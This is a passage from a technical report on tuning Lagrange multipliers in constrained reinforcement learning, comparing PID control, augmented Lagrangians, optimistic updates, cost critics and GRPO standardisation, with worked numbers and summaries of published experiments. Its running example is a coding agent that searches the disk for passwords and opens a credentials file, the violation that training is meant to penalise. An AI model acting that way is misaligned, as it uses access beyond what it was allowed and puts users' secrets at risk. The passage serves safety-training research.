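No developer runs the policy step to completion for a language-model agent. At the other extreme, the trainer takes one gradient step per batch and uses the same batch and the same μ for the penalty and the multiplier. In the two-number model, with a policy step size of 0.1 and κ = 1, a swing then takes 13 updates to halve, whatever the value of μ. Dual ascent gave the same figure when the trainer updated λ before the policy, because the two algorithms are identical. When the trainer updates λ first, the policy step uses max(0, λ + K_I(measured cost − d)), which is the effective price with μ = K_I.

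A developer who already updates λ before the policy therefore gains nothing from the standard augmented Lagrangian with single gradient steps. To get more damping, they would have to either use a larger coefficient in the penalty than in the multiplier update, or take several policy steps per batch and recalculate the effective multiplier as the policy changes. With a penalty coefficient of 1 and K_I = 0.5, both applied to the same batch, and λ updated after the policy, the swings halve in 8.5 updates, the same as with a proportional gain of 1.

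### Two descriptions of the same friction

Stooke and colleagues considered the quadratic penalty when they proposed proportional control, and listed a disadvantage. In the equation that treats the policy as a mass on a spring, the penalty changes the friction from A to:

A + μ∇g∇gᵀ + μg∇²g

Here g is the excess cost. The second term is the damping that a proportional gain also provides. The third term depends on the cost's curvature and can remove damping, for example when the cost is above the limit and curves downwards.

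This difference comes from how the terms are grouped. The matrix A contains λ∇²g, and under proportional control λ includes the proportional part, K_P g. Both methods therefore have the extra curvature, but proportional control includes it in A, while the augmented Lagrangian has it as a separate term. If K_P = μ, both methods apply the same total multiplier to the constraint at every moment, so the policy follows the same path.

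Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, prove the general result for continuous time. PID control of the multipliers is a gradient flow on the augmented Lagrangian, in which the policy moves downhill and the multipliers uphill. The proportional gain is the coefficient of the quadratic term, and the integral gain sets the speed of the multipliers. The derivative gain does not appear in the augmented Lagrangian. It slows the policy's movement in directions that change the cost, as it does in the two-number model. The proof for the derivative term covers only equality constraints. For an upper limit, like the coding agent's, the derivative term interacts with the multiplier's floor at zero. The paper leaves this interaction as an open problem, so its result for this type of constraint covers only PI control.

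For convex problems, the system also provably converges with any positive proportional and integral gains. This guarantee depends on continuous time and exact constraint values, whereas a real trainer updates in discrete steps and estimates the constraint values.

In practice, the two methods differ mainly within an update. A PID rule fixes λ for the whole update, whereas the quadratic term can respond as the policy changes over several passes through a batch. This is useful only if the trainer can estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's episodes.

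### Squaring a noisy average

The formulas so far use the true average cost, J_C, but a trainer has only a noisy measurement of it. The square of that measurement exceeds the square of J_C, on average, by exactly the variance of the noise. Suppose the coding agent's true violation rate equals its limit of 5 per cent, so the penalty should be zero. With 32 independent episodes, the variance of the measured rate is 0.05 × 0.95/32 = 0.0015. The average squared excess is therefore also 0.0015, the same as for an agent with a steady excess of 3.9 percentage points.

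Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which multiplies an estimate of the excess cost by an estimate of the cost's gradient. If both estimates come from the same batch, their errors are correlated. A batch that happens to contain many violations produces both a large penalty weight and many violating episodes to apply it to.

For costs of 0 or 1, the size of the error is easy to derive. Let p be the true violation rate, C an episode's cost, n the number of episodes and s the gradient of the episode's log-probability. An episode contributes 1/n of its own cost to the batch average, and the other episodes are independent of it. If the policy gradient uses p as its baseline, the average product contains the extra term:

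(μ/n) E[(C − p)² s] = μ(1 − 2p)/n × ∇J_C

With 32 episodes and p = 0.05, the effective multiplier applied to the agent is too high by 0.028μ on average. This error is about a tenth of the correct multiplier of 0.25 when μ = 1, but it grows to 0.28 when μ = 10, which is more than the correct multiplier itself.

The multiplier can offset much of this error. Its update is linear in the measured cost, so sampling error does not bias it, and λ settles 0.028μ lower. At a μ of about 9, λ reaches zero and can fall no further. Above that, the agent stays below its limit and loses some task success. The floor on the effective price adds a smaller error in the same direction. At μ = 10 and λ = 0.25, a batch without violations would give a price of −0.25, which the floor raises to zero. Since 19 per cent of batches contain no violations, the average price rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

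PI control and dual ascent have the same problem when they update λ before the policy, because they also set λ from the batch they then train on. Their gains are usually smaller, so the error is usually smaller too. At K_I = 0.5, the error is 0.014.

The simplest remedy is to split the 32 episodes into two halves and calculate the penalty coefficient from one and the gradient from the other. This removes the correlation but raises the standard error of the coefficient from 3.9 to 5.4 points. Calculating a separate coefficient for each episode from the other 31 uses the data more efficiently. If the batch contains several attempts at each task, the trainer should leave out every attempt at that episode's task, since their constraint costs tend to be similar.

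The trainer can also use a lagged estimate, taking the excess cost for the quadratic term from the previous batch, whose sampling error is independent of the new batch's. In the two-number model with μ = 1 and K_I = 0.5, the swings halve in about 8 updates with or without this lag. The extra delay would matter more if the episodes were already several updates old.

### Augmented PPO on eight simulated tasks

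APPO, proposed by Dai and colleagues, combines the augmented Lagrangian with PPO. It estimates the new policy's reward and cost from the old policy's episodes and clips both estimates as PPO does, so the quadratic term can respond during the passes through a batch. The loss squares a batch estimate of the cost, so it has the bias derived above. The loss also appears to contain a misprint, since it subtracts the current excess where the derivation adds it.

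The experiments cover two running tasks with a speed limit, two tasks that require moving in a circle inside a boundary, and four navigation or button-pressing tasks with hazards. In each cell of this table, the first number is the average return and the number in brackets is the average cost:

| Task | Cost limit | Dual ascent | PID control | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 103.1 | 998 (80.9) | 1,039 (100.8) | 1,063 (102.2) |
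| Humanoid, running | 20.1 | 4,954 (13.7) | 4,990 (16.6) | 4,989 (18.8) |
| Ball, circle | 3 | 728 (2.7) | 761 (2.6) | 768 (2.3) |
| Car, circle | 3 | 1,240 (1.8) | 1,205 (2.1) | 1,263 (2.1) |
| Point, navigation | 25 | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 23.6 (24.3) |
| Car, navigation | 25 | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) | 28.1 (18.5) |
| Point, buttons | 25 | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 8.6 (20.4) |
| Car, buttons | 25 | 1.8 (23.9) | 1.0 (20.7) | 2.2 (23.9) |

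All three methods met every limit on average, so the final costs do not show that APPO is safer. Its advantage is higher return, which on Ant, at least, it got by using more of the permitted cost. Dai and colleagues also compared it with five other algorithms. Among all the algorithms that met the limit, APPO had the highest return on six tasks, tied with dual ascent on one and came just behind PID control on another.

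The results on the harder tasks are very uncertain. On the task where a car presses buttons, APPO's return was 2.2 ± 2.4 and its cost was 23.9 ± 52.3 (95 per cent intervals). The learning curves for Ant give clearer evidence for damping. With dual ascent, the multiplier lagged well behind the cost and both oscillated. PID control reduced the oscillation, and APPO stayed closest to the limit.

Dai and colleagues also tested the quadratic penalty without the multiplier. They tuned the settings on a navigation task for a cost limit of 50, then changed the limit to 25. The full method adapted to the new limit, and they credit the multiplier for this. A quadratic penalty alone, like a proportional gain, leaves the cost above the limit by an amount that disappears only as μ goes to infinity. Dai and colleagues prove that some finite μ is enough when the multiplier is included.

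To avoid choosing μ by hand, APPO multiplies it by a constant factor whenever the violation exceeds 1/μ. This rule would need changes for the coding agent. At μ = 1, the violation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible when the cost is 0 or 1, so μ would never grow. Once μ passes about 25, the threshold falls below the 3.9-point sampling error of a 32-episode batch. Noise alone could then raise μ repeatedly, and the rule never lowers it.

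### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives the penalty the same weight in every state, although a coding agent may have a much stronger incentive to violate the constraint in some repositories than in others. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that maps each state to its own multiplier. Their constraint is also stricter than a limit on the average, because it applies to every starting state separately.

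Plain dual ascent is even less stable when a network sets the multiplier for each state than when the multiplier is a single number. States share the network's weights, so raising the multiplier in one dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on them can erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues add the quadratic penalty to the policy's objective and replace gradient ascent on the multiplier with regression. For each state, the trainer calculates the target max(0, λ + μ × predicted excess), and the network learns to match it by minimising the squared error. The trainer updates the network once every 200 policy steps and raises μ gradually to at most 5.

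Zhang and colleagues tested the method, ALaM, on eight tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs per task. All the Lagrangian methods were built on the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, which makes this comparison fairer than most. The multiplier network with plain dual ascent oscillated strongly and sometimes lost return as a result. ALaM was more stable and had the best overall balance of return and cost. When they kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient ascent for the network, the oscillations increased again, so the penalty alone is not enough to stabilise a multiplier network.

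In the same comparison, PID control and a single-multiplier version of APPO reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return, whereas Dai and colleagues had found that APPO raised it. Each group tested its own method against its own implementation of the alternatives, so their agreement that a quadratic penalty damps the loop is more reliable than either group's result about returns.

The convergence proof for ALaM covers an idealised version in which the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, each policy step finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent every multiplier exactly. Applying ALaM to a language-model agent would also require predicting the future cost from each state.

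### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update uses a forecast of the next gradient instead of the latest gradient. Li and colleagues apply this idea to both the policy and the multiplier. In the practical version for language models, the update for the multiplier λ uses twice the current excess of cost over the limit minus the previous excess, which extends the latest trend by one step. If the measured cost falls from 0.11 to 0.07 with a limit of 0.05, plain dual ascent uses an excess of 0.02 and still raises λ. The optimistic rule uses 2 × 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.02 and already lowers it.

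Written for an additive update with step size K_I, the change in λ is:

K_I × (current excess) + K_I × (current excess − previous excess)

The first part is integral control and the second is proportional control with the same gain. The optimistic rule is a PI controller with K_P = K_I, so the developer chooses one gain instead of two. In the two-number model with K_I = 0.5, if only the multiplier uses the optimistic rule, a swing halves in about 13 updates instead of 27.

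The main theorem concerns the last policy, not the average over training. The distance from the solution, which combines the divergence between the two policies with the squared error in the multipliers, stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every update. The theorem assumes exact expectations and a policy that can take any probability distribution over responses, and it relies on curvature from the penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a neural network with sampled gradients, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

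They illustrate the difference with two possible responses. The first has a reward of 1, but the agent may choose it at most 30 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, standard updates fail to converge, while optimistic updates settle at the solution. The failure fits the two-number model, in which swings grow if both updates use old values and the curvature near the solution is below λ's step size. Their penalty strength of 0.05 gives a curvature of 0.05/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.24, well below 0.6. The model also predicts that the swings would die out without optimism if the trainer updated λ first, so the example may overstate the need for the optimistic rule.

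Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 27,000 prompts, using learned models from the Safe RLHF project to score helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. At these step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores.

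Of these tests, this one is closest to the coding agent's situation, because a learned model assigned the cost. But it used single responses, not long episodes with tools, and it used the same kind of learned scores for training and evaluation, so it would not have revealed a bias in the cost model. It also does not show whether optimistic updates work better than standard updates with well-chosen step sizes, or better than PI control with separate gains.

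Li and colleagues update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive but makes each change proportional to its current value, so a small λ grows slowly. With a step size of 0.5, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.25 takes an accumulated excess of about 6.4, compared with 0.48 for the usual additive update.

### Calculating λ from the current batch alone

The remaining method removes the running total altogether. Structural Dual Adaptation, the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces the all-or-nothing response of λ to the current cost with a smooth one. After each batch, it chooses the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises:

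ω log E[exp((R − λC)/ω)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2B)

The temperature ω and the constant B are settings. The quadratic term in λ makes large multipliers expensive, so the solution no longer jumps. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for a solution between the two ends:

λ = B × (J_C + w(λ) − d)

Here w(λ) is a weighted average of the episodes' costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, R − λC. If the most successful episodes are also the ones with violations, w is higher than the ordinary average and λ rises. The penalty starts as soon as J_C + w(0) exceeds d, which can happen while J_C is well below the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start at half the limit. The trainer finds λ by ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining range in each round. Fifteen rounds narrow a range of 10 to about 0.02.

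Because λ depends only on the current batch, it cannot stay high after the cost has fallen. But without an accumulated error, the cost may not settle at the limit d. At equilibrium, it equals d + λ/B − w(λ), which can be above or below d. Yu and colleagues show that the solution is exactly right only if B equals the correct multiplier divided by w at that multiplier. A developer would therefore need to know the correct multiplier to set B exactly.

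Suppose 5 per cent of the coding agent's episodes contain violations, and all of these succeed, while half of the clean episodes do. With ω = 1 and the default B = 0.1, λ would be only 0.007. B would have to be about 4.4 for λ to reach the correct multiplier of 0.25 at the limit. With 32 episodes per batch and the policy held fixed, sampling error would then give λ a standard deviation of about 0.3, ignoring the floor at zero, compared with a long-run value of 0.065 for dual ascent at K_I = 0.5. A rule without memory reacts quickly but needs much larger batches to keep λ steady.

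The earlier comparison, in which this method broke the limit far less often than PPO-Lag on two walking robots, fits this account. On Ant, its average cost ended at 19.7 against a limit of 25, so part of the improvement came from settling further below the limit. Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation (a test that removes parts of the method), replacing the current average cost in the formula with a fixed margin of half the limit. The cost on Ant then exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates, compared with 6.7 per cent for the full method, so adapting to the current cost helped beyond simply starting the penalty early.

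Yu and colleagues also tested the method on HASARD, a set of six tasks at three difficulty levels, in which the agent sees only first-person images. It was the only method that met the cost limit in all 18 settings, and in each one it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. However, the baselines were archived runs, and on the first level of one task, Armament Burden, the method scored 19.5 while PPO without a cost limit scored 9.7. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so this gap must come from something other than better enforcement of the limit, such as more successful exploration or different training settings.

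The convergence proof applies to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, and requires the combined response of the policy and λ to be weak enough. Yu and colleagues did not test the method on language models, and their simulators used a fixed rule to supply the cost. If a biased judge supplied the cost instead, both J_C and w(λ) would be wrong, and the error would directly affect λ at every update.

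## Cost value heads and critic-free estimates

Each training update uses the costs from a batch of episodes twice. The multiplier update compares their average with the limit d, and the policy step uses them to estimate which of the agent's actions led to the cost and make those actions less likely. The two-number model reduced the policy step to a single step size, η, but in practice η depends on how the trainer assigns cost to actions. With some common estimators, the policy responds less to λ as violations become rare, and sometimes it does not respond at all.

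### An average for λ and credit for actions

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an inaccurate value estimate can still improve a policy if it ranks the actions correctly. Correct ranking is not enough for the multiplier update, which compares the estimated cost with an absolute threshold, so a small error near that threshold can move λ in the wrong direction.

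For example, suppose a learned predictor always gives half the true cost. This halves the penalty on every action in the policy step, and doubling λ restores it. If the same predictor were also used to update λ, the loop would settle at a predicted violation rate of 5 per cent while the true rate was 10 per cent.

The multiplier should therefore normally depend on the costs that the judge assigned to whole episodes. Their average contains sampling error and any bias of the judge, but no error from another learned model. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) follows this rule when training teams of simulated robots to share tasks such as carrying a load. For the policy step, it divides the cost of a violation among the robots according to how strongly each robot's actions affected the violation, calculated from the equations of motion. The multiplier λ depends only on the average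 undivided cost of complete episodes.

A predictor that moves 30 per cent of the way towards the newest batch at each update also lags, like the moving average that made a stable loop unstable at K_I = 0.5. Many predictors discount later costs as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 80 steps into an episode counts only 0.45 times as much as one at the start.

When a time limit cuts an episode short, adding the predicted remaining cost to the cost so far probably gives a better estimate for updating λ than leaving the episode out.

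### How a cost value head works

A cost value head, or cost critic, is a learned output that predicts the cost still to come from a given point in an episode. It can be a small extra layer on the policy network or a network of its own. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the standard definitions, which without discounting are:

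- V_C(s) is the expected cost from state s to the end of the episode
- Q_C(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a
- A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) is the cost advantage

A positive cost advantage, A_C, means the action has a higher expected cost than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The trainer can estimate it from a single step as c + V_C(next state) − V_C(current state), where c is the cost of the step. It estimates the reward advantage, A_R, in the same way using a second head, and the policy update uses A_R − λA_C.

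A single head could instead predict the combined quantity r − λc, but its predictions would depend on the value λ had when it learned them. Suppose the head learned while λ was 0.25, and λ has since risen to 0.71. If an action has no immediate cost but raises the expected future cost by 0.4, its estimated value should fall by 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.28, but the head still subtracts only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Until the head relearns, the policy responds partly to the old multiplier, which adds delay to the loop.

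Separate heads avoid this because, for a given policy, neither the expected reward nor the expected cost depends on λ, so the trainer can apply a new λ immediately. A single head does less harm if the trainer sums the actual rewards and costs to the end of the episode. The head then serves only as a baseline, and a wrong baseline makes the gradient noisier without biasing it.

### Credit within a 100-step episode

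Suppose the coding agent opens a credentials file at step 60 of a 100-step episode, and 5 per cent of its episodes contain a violation. An accurate cost head might give these values:

| Steps | Agent's action | V_C before | V_C after | Cost of the step | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–58 | edits code and runs tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | searches the disk for passwords | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.25 |
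| 60 | opens the credentials file | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | +0.70 |
| 61–100 | finishes the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages add up to 0.95, the episode's cost of 1 minus the 0.05 expected at the start. The head assigns all of it to the two steps that mattered, whereas GRPO would penalise all 100 steps equally.

The predicted cost drops to zero after step 60 because an episode's cost can't exceed 1. The head can learn this only if its input shows that a violation has already happened. Zheng and colleagues face the same problem because they define an episode's cost as its worst violation, so each step adds only the amount by which its violation exceeds the previous worst. They give their cost heads the previous worst value as an extra input. A language model's transcript contains the earlier violation, but the head still has to learn to detect it.

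Rare violations make a cost value head hard to train. If 5% of episodes contain a violation, a batch of 32 episodes has 1.6 violations on average. A head that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.05, while the best constant prediction, 0.05, has an error of 0.0475. The training loss therefore barely penalises a head that ignores violations.

Late costs add to the problem. If the judge reads only the finished transcript, the cost of a violation at step 60 arrives at step 100. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which blends the prediction errors of later steps and, at a common setting, gives each further step 5 per cent less weight. If the cost value head has learned nothing and predicts 0.05 at every step, step 100 gets a cost advantage of 0.95 and step 60 gets 0.12. Training then discourages the routine steps at the end far more than the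 violation. Without the decay, every step would get 0.95, which is no better or worse than GRPO's uniform blame.

A judge that also marks the step of the violation removes the delay. Marking the step also helps without a cost head. Steps 61 to 100 cannot have caused a violation at step 60, so the trainer can exempt them from the penalty.

### Why cost heads underestimate

Even if a cost head's errors average zero, choosing actions for their low predicted cost favours actions whose cost the head has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.10, and the head independently predicts 0.05 or 0.15 for each with equal probability. The lower prediction is 0.05 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.075. If the head then learns from its own predictions for later states, the underestimate spreads to earlier states.

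Wu and colleagues combined a multiplier with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses data from older policies. The predicted costs were far below the average over 100 test episodes of the current policy, and the policies broke their cost limits. Asynchronous training of language-model agents also uses data from older policies, so a cost head there could also underestimate costs.

To counter the bias, Wu and colleagues trained several cost networks from different starting weights and used the mean of their predictions plus k standard deviations as the cost estimate. If four networks predict 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so with k = 2 the estimate is 0.095. The higher estimate improved compliance, but it can also rule out good policies. Adding the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian let them lower k to 0.5 on the two tasks they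 examined most closely, with smaller oscillations and fewer violations than a much larger k produced without the penalty. As the policy settled, the networks' predictions converged and the amount added to the mean shrank.

Their method uses the raised estimate for both the policy step and the λ update. For the coding agent, using the raised estimate only in the policy step would be safer. λ would then settle somewhat lower, offsetting the extra caution, and the average violation rate would still meet the limit.

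Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two methods that train on fresh data: PID control of the multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation, which enforces the limit within each policy step instead of learning a multiplier. In both, predicted costs were consistently below the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The paper's theoretical argument fits these methods less well, because it assumes that the policy directly minimises the head's predictions, whereas PPO's cost head learns from the costs of actions the agent took. A head that lags while costs are rising would also underestimate them, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

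A remedy called MICE keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to new states according to their similarity to the ten nearest states in memory. The weight on this extra cost rises when the cost value head's predictions are below the costs observed in sampled episodes and falls when they are above.

In tests on eight simulated robot tasks with six runs each, MICE greatly reduced violations during training and kept returns comparable to the baselines. Its prediction error approached zero. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant lowered returns, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every prediction therefore works less well than raising the predictions near known dangers.

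The simulator reported every cost without error, but Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy. If a language model judged the costs, a false alarm would put a harmless state into the memory and discourage the agent from returning to similar ones. They suggest storing a state only when its expected total cost exceeds a threshold, which reduces the effect of any single error.

If λ depends on whole-episode costs, a cost value head that underestimates costs cannot change the limit. The penalty would be too small at first, but λ would rise until the average cost came down to 5 per cent. But if the head underestimates some dangerous actions more than others, the penalty falls on the wrong ones, and the agent gives up more reward than necessary to meet the limit.

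### Groups without a cost signal

Critic-free estimates compare several attempts at the same task, so they need no value head. With groups of eight and a violation rate of 5 per cent, about 66 per cent of groups (0.95⁸) contain no violation. Every attempt in such a group has the same cost, so the group gives the policy no information about cost, however large λ is. The same is true if all eight attempts contain a violation.

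The policy's response to λ therefore changes with the violation rate. The table uses a very simple policy with only one adjustable number, the log-odds of a violation. The last two columns give the average push against violations for each unit of λ, with and without group standardisation of the cost:

| Violation rate | Groups with no cost signal | Push, centred cost | Push, standardised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
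| 30% | 6% | 0.184 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.079 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.009 | 0.03 |

A given change in the log-odds also changes the violation rate less when violations are rare. As the violation rate falls from 30 to 5 per cent, the combined effect reduces η by a factor of 15 to 20. If η were 0.1 at the start of training and 0.005 near the limit, a swing at K_I = 0.5 would take 27 updates to halve at the start and more than 500 near the limit. A real model has billions of weights, and its optimiser rescales the gradients, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

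Real groups probably contain even less information, because violations are more likely on some tasks than others. In the extreme case, one task in twenty always leads to a violation and the others never do. The violation rate is then 5 per cent, but no group contains both outcomes, so λ would rise throughout training without changing the agent's behaviour.

Larger groups help, since only 4 per cent of groups of 64 attempts have no violation, but they take a lot of compute when each attempt lasts an hour or more. Subtracting the average cost of the whole batch instead of the group's own average takes less compute. Eight violating attempts at one task would then each have a centred cost of about 0.95, so training would discourage all of them.

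To avoid uninformative groups, Han kept only the 130 of 598 harmful requests on which four answers from the initial model included both harmful and harmless ones. This gives the policy step more to compare but changes the average cost that λ depends on. If the coding agent's trainer kept only groups with at least one violation, the measured rate would be 15 per cent when the true rate was 5 per cent. The multiplier update should include the groups that the policy step leaves out.

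### How group standardisation changes the price of a violation

In a group of eight attempts with one violation, the mean cost is 0.125, so the violating attempt has a centred cost of 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.331 gives a normalised cost of 2.65. In a group of eight with four violations, each violating attempt has a normalised cost of only 1.00. λ alone therefore no longer sets the penalty for a violation, which also depends on how many other attempts at the same task contained one.

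The problem is worse if the judge returns probabilities instead of 0 or 1. Seven scores of 0.01 and one of 0.02 produce exactly the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1. Group standardisation can therefore penalise a meaningless difference between clean episodes as heavily as a certain violation.

Standard GRPO would first calculate R − λC for each attempt and then standardise the result. Suppose that four of eight attempts are clean successes, three are clean failures and one is a success with a violation. The advantages are:

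| λ | Clean success | Clean failure | Success with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the penalty on the violation by less than a factor of three, and the penalty cannot exceed about 2.65 at any λ. Raising λ also shrinks the difference between success and failure from 2.00 to 0.31, so the agent learns much less about the task from this group.

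Girgis and colleagues derive the reason from σ_R, σ_C and σ_S, the group's standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the sum R − λC. Standardising the sum gives the standardised cost an effective weight of λσ_C/σ_S and the standardised reward a weight of σ_R/σ_S. Because σ_S depends on λ, changing λ alters both weights. In the example, the cost's weight rises only from 0.66 to 1.03, while the reward's weight falls from 0.97 to 0.15. With several constraints, raising one multiplier also changes the weights of the other costs.

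Sometimes λ cancels completely. For a harmful request in Han's experiments, the reward was 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, and the penalty was λp. The reward minus the penalty is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Subtracting the group mean leaves a factor of 1 + λ in every score. The standard deviation contains the same factor, so dividing by it removes λ. The multiplier still rises when the cost is over the limit, but this doesn't change the policy's updates.

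In three training runs with calibrated scores, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, above the 10 per cent limit. On held-out prompts, 10.2 per cent of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent for standard GRPO without a constraint.

For the coding agent, the same cancellation happens whenever all attempts in a group earn the same reward. If all eight succeed and one contains a violation, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 10. Dual ascent therefore can't adjust the penalty gradually in such groups, because a tiny multiplier has the same effect as a large one.

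### Keeping λ out of the denominator

Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and the cost separately, then combine them into the advantage Z_R − λZ_C, where Z_R and Z_C are the standardised values. Neither denominator contains λ, so raising λ increases the penalty in proportion and leaves the difference between success and failure unchanged, at 2.07 in the example. The penalty still depends on the number of violations in the group, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly.

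They also normalise the weights on the reward and all the costs to sum to 1. This keeps a large multiplier from making the whole update too large, but a higher weight on one constraint then means lower weights elsewhere.

The other way to preserve the meaning of λ is to subtract the group mean without dividing. Lamb and colleagues train their budget-limited tool agents with a version of GRPO that does this. For costs of 0 or 1 and independent attempts, the average cost gradient is then correct up to a constant factor, which is 7/8 for groups of eight. λ still sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, but the cost signal is weaker when violations are rare.

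Han compared both methods in three runs each, using calibrated scores. With unscaled advantages, the constraint reduced harmful responses from 13.1 to 6.1 per cent. With separate standardisation, the final rate was 4.8 per cent, but the policy moved about twice as far from the initial model. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked less well. In single runs, 8.3 per cent of responses were harmful without the constraint and 7.5 per cent with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With this scaling, a larger λ on harmful requests increases the batch's standard deviation, which weakens the training signal from harmless requests.

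### Constrained GRPO in three settings

Girgis and colleagues first tested separate standardisation in a small grid world. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1 per cent on each type of violation. They trained five policies with each method for 8,000 updates, using groups of eight.

When they standardised the sum, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limits as the multipliers adjusted, and learning was more stable. A further test with fixed penalties showed the same pattern. With the standardised sum, a weight of only 0.01 on lava brought visits to lava close to their minimum. This is the expected effect of the cancellation in groups where every attempt reaches the goal.

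The driving experiments used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that planned four seconds of driving at a time. The limits allowed collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction in at most 1 per cent of scenes each. The final test used harder scenes than ordinary driving:

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
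|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Standardised sum | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Separate standardisation | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

None of the methods met all the limits on the real test scenes, shown in the first two columns of results. The multipliers give clearer evidence about the loop. With the standardised sum, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the policy never reached the target. With separate standardisation, road compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps, and when collisions later increased, the collision multiplier rose too.

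These results do not show that learned value functions are inferior. PPO caused fewer collisions and had the best score on the synthetic scenes, although its cars made less progress along their routes.

In the mathematics experiments, the reward favoured short answers to school problems, and the constraints set targets for correctness and correct formatting. The share of correct answers was:

| Model size | Standardised sum | Separate standardisation | PPO with a multiplier |
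|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate standardisation beat the standardised sum at every model size, by 5 to 16 percentage points. Its advantage over PPO disappeared with the largest model, although its answers were about a fifth shorter. The driving and mathematics tasks both had short outputs and costs that a program could check, so they did not test what happens when GRPO spreads the penalty for one violation over a hundred steps.

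### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardisation to a robot arm that follows written instructions and must avoid obstacles. The policy trains in a learned video model that predicts the robot's camera view, so no real collisions occur. A learned cost model estimates the probability of contact at each step. An episode's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the multiplier depends on the average cost over a group of 16 simulated episodes.

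This cost covers the whole episode, but it averages the 16 highest contact probabilities, which can hide a brief collision. If one probability is 0.9 and the other fifteen are 0.05, the cost is about 0.10, half the limit of 0.2. The average predicted cost at the checkpoint used for the results was also about 0.10. The paper cautions that meeting this limit does not show that the robot meets a limit on real collisions.

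In simulation, the trained policy completed 53.3 per cent of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0 per cent for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With obstacles in new positions, the two were almost equal, at 49.6 and 49.5 per cent.

The adaptive multiplier contributed little to these results. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and with K_I = 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, λ could fall by at most 0.01 per update, so its starting value mattered a great deal. On one task, collision-free success was 38 per cent when λ started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. In a separate comparison starting from 0.3, a fixed multiplier achieved 46 per cent and an adaptive one 48 per cent. Agents whose episodes take hours may get similarly few updates, in which case a good estimator cannot make up for a poor initial λ.

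### Choosing an estimator for long episodes

None of these experiments trained a language-model agent on episodes of a hundred or more tool calls. The recommendations in this table therefore rest mainly on how the estimators work:

| Estimator | Suits long episodes when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of whole-episode costs, for λ | batches are large enough for the limit | sampling error when violations are rare |
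| Separate reward and cost heads | violations are frequent enough to learn from, preferably with the step marked | predicted costs may be too low or assign blame to the wrong steps |
| One head for r − λc | λ is fixed or changes very slowly | predictions go stale when λ moves |
| Group comparison, centred only | a value head is impractical and groups contain both clean and violating attempts | every step gets the same blame, and rare violations give a weak signal |
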